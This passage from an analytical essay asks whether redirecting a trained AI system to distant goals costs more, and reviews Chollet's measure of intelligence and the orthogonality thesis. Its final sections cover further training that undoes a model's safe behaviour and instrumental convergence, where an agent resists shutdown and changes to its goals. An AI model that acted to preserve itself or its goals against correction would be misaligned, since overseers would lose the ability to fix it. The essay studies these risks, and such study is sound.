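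A defender can reply that the difference is a translator, which someone has to supply only once. If an odd goal takes a lot of training because the model lacks a concept such as "number of letters e", all later goals that use the concept should need little training once the model has learned it. So if the tenth odd goal of a given kind takes as much training as the first, a missing translator isn't the explanation.

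### When the rise is true by definition

The claim that cost rises with distance is empty if we measure distance by cost. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a quantity that could easily lead to this mistake, the generalisation difficulty from one task to another:

difficulty(T₁ → T₂) = H(S₂ | S₁) / H(S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the shortest programs that solve the two tasks well enough, and H is description length, which Achille, Paolini and colleagues write as K in their distance. In the earlier photo-sorting example, the difficulty of going from the hundred kinds of object to cats and dogs is 100 / 300 = 0.33, and the difficulty of going the other way is 800 / 1,000 = 0.8.

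This is a sensible definition of difficulty. But if we also measure adaptation cost in bits added to the source, the cost is the same quantity as the unnormalised distance, so no experiment could show that it doesn't rise with distance. If we measure cost in labelled examples instead, the claim that it rises with distance can be false. For example, pretraining Yu and Guth's networks on one random table made the next one faster to learn but no shorter to describe.

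The studies that measured distance independently found curves that were flat or rose gradually over the ranges they tested. Whether a rise counts as steep depends on the scale used for distance.

The argument doesn't need distance, only two goals that are equally small, equally short to describe and equally hard for a new network, where the pretrained model needs far more training to learn one than the other. We can check that the goals match without using the pretrained model, so this version isn't circular. The closest evidence is the robot arm that could not learn push-wall after sweep-into but later learned window-close much better, although a new network learns either task. The comparison is imperfect because the objects changed along with the goal and the arm was trained on the two tasks at different points in the sequence.

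### What a high cost can come from

If we found such a pair of goals, the difference could still have causes other than capacity.

| Cause of the high cost | What would lower it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Supplying the facts | Birthplaces that the pretraining text never mentioned |
| A weak adaptation method | A better method with the same model and data | A continuous training schedule, worth 9.92 times as much code data |
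| An inefficient way of specifying the goal | A shorter specification | Reversing a sorter by relabelling notes instead of adding a line of code |
| Lack of capacity | None of the above | People trying to solve packing puzzles in four dimensions |

A researcher could put the relevant facts in the prompt, tune the method for each goal, and state the goal in words as well as by example. Any remaining difference is an upper limit on how much capacity explains, because a better method might later shrink it. A large remaining difference would therefore support the third premise but not prove it.

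The best support for that premise is an account of why a system's abilities and its goal might be inseparable. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on agent design, contrasts two kinds of agent. A planner has a model of the world, a search procedure and a reward function as separate parts. It predicts the consequences of possible actions and picks the plan with the highest reward, so changing its goal means replacing only the reward function. The other kind has learned a policy that directly gives a good action for one particular reward, and its knowledge of the world may include only what mattered for that reward.

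The 5 by 5 grid with coloured squares shows the trade-off between stored policies and planning. The agent with stored policies for red and blue could not reach the green square two steps away. A planner with a map could go straight there, but it would have to search for the route first. Each step offers five actions, so looking two steps ahead means comparing 25 sequences, and looking ten steps ahead means comparing almost 10 million, unless the planner reuses partial results. Training a policy does the search in advance, but only for the goals it trains on.

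According to the essay, full flexibility therefore takes a great deal of resources, and agents built for a narrow range of tasks will tend to lose it. On this account, an agent redirected to a distant goal lacks information that its training never required it to keep. The same weights make up both the agent's knowledge and its capacity, so no short message could restore what is missing.

The account applies less clearly to language models, because pretraining a model to predict all kinds of text favors keeping information that serves many goals. One reader of the essay commented that foundation models (large models trained for general use) seem good at pursuing any goal that is plausible under their training data.

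### Intelligence within a scope

Chollet reaches the argument's conclusion by a different route. He defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, and he rejects a universal scale as conceptually unsound. The scope is a subjective choice, since someone has to decide how much each task is worth.

He argues that even human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, which psychologists explain by a general factor. But the tests include only tasks that people can do. If we tested running, swimming and throwing, we would expect to find a general factor for physical fitness too, but it would not help us predict how a fit person would do on Venus.

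His best example is a reversed goal. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of points, and people find nearly optimal routes when there are few points on a flat page. When psychologists asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The points were the same and only one word of the goal changed, so neither the inputs nor the length of the description explains the difference.

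This is good evidence that human ability is not neutral between a goal and its reverse. It is weaker evidence that redirecting people takes much effort, because the rule that beat them can be stated in one sentence, and anyone who heard it could presumably apply it and do as well. Although their natural strategy suited one goal, their ability to follow a better strategy was not specific to that goal.

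Chollet's own measure also shows why a rising adaptation cost need not mean lower capacity. Each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the share it gains from relevant new information in training. Generalisation difficulty here is the share found in neither the starting system nor the shortest program that fits the training situations. Suppose one system learns two equally valuable targets, one near and one far, to the same level of skill.

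| Target | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Far | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The far target takes 3.5 times as much information from training as the near one, but the system is equally efficient on both. It needs more experience on the far target only because its priors contain less of the solution, so on this definition the extra experience is not evidence of a lack of intelligence.

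*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, calls this efficiency a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

### Neutrality over practical goals

The AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further than Chollet. He argues that humans only seem general to themselves and points out how badly they play chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

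His reply is about what a system can learn at all, and "enough time, memory and data" doesn't specify how much is enough. His reply would be consistent with a network that could learn every task but needed a million times more data for some than for others.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should specialise instead of aiming for generality. Yet its proposed goal is an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, which is also a general capacity, though over a bounded set of tasks. Its disagreement with proponents of generality is therefore partly about how wide that set should be and how quickly a system should learn each task in it.

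A defender of general capacity can take up this bounded version and claim neutrality over practical goals, meaning goals that someone can state briefly and achieve with the available information. The claim would be that redirecting the system to any two such goals costs about the same, say within a factor of three, after allowing for their difficulty. Post-trained language models give this claim some support, since they gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. So do the reinforcement learning models that take a new reward as a short list of numbers, though only for rewards that their features can express.

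The no-free-lunch theorems don't refute this claim, because practical goals are a small and structured set. But the claim is true by definition if we call a goal practical only when existing models can easily be adapted to it. To test the claim, we have to choose the goals before measuring how easily models can be adapted to them, for example by drawing goals at random from job descriptions or from requests that people have made.

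### Orthogonality without equal cost

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally hard to give a system. Bostrom (2012) defends the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

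Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, as we would expect if goals with longer descriptions were harder to give to an AI.

Yudkowsky likewise says that a design need not suit every goal equally. His example is a version of AIXI that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily rework to care about making diamonds. Even the strong form of the thesis describes finished agents, not the work of turning one into another, so it would be compatible with a steep cost curve for every model in use.

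*General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version that is closer to engineering. It argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. This claim concerns what builders could do from the start, and it also allows that some goals may take more resources to build in than others.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the combinations are logically possible but denies that all of them are likely. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open will have an advantage. If this is right, some goals will be more common than others among surviving agents, even if all goals are equally easy to install.

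### What claims about AI risk need

Different claims about the danger of AI need different things from the cost of redirection.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The goals of capable systems will be almost unrelated to their intelligence | Roughly equal cost across goals, among other things |
| Someone can adapt a released model to a particular harmful use | Low cost for that use |
| Later training can undo a model's safe behaviour | Low cost for the return to unsafe behaviour |
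| A highly capable system with a harmful goal is possible | Nothing about cost |
| A system can acquire a harmful goal in its original training | Nothing about cost |
| Systems with very different final goals will try to survive and keep their goals | Nothing about cost |

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers of defending only the claim that dangerous combinations are possible, then relying on the much stronger claim in the first row. The argument from rising cost could count against that stronger claim, because if some goals were far harder to instil than others, developers would presumably end up with the easier ones more often. Even if all goals were equally easy to instil, the stronger claim wouldn't follow, because developers don't choose goals at random.

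The risk of misuse depends on how hard it is to redirect a model towards particular goals. A model could be almost impossible to redirect towards counting grains of sand and still need only a few examples to write fraudulent emails, since web text contains many such emails. The harmful goals people have are often common in web text, so a steep rise in difficulty for strange goals would offer little protection. Ji and colleagues' models gave unsafe answers in place of safe ones after some further training, which is more relevant evidence here than any curve of difficulty against task distance.

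The last three claims in the table don't involve redirection. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* starts from the principle that training favours motivations that lead to behaviour that gets selected. Different motivations can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a system could acquire a harmful one the first time it is trained, without anyone redirecting it later.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with a wide range of final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. One is self-preservation, and another is preventing changes to their final goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal that it still has. This reverses the usual significance of a high redirection cost, because developers who discover that a capable system has a harmful goal will want to redirect it, and the higher that cost, the worse their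 position.
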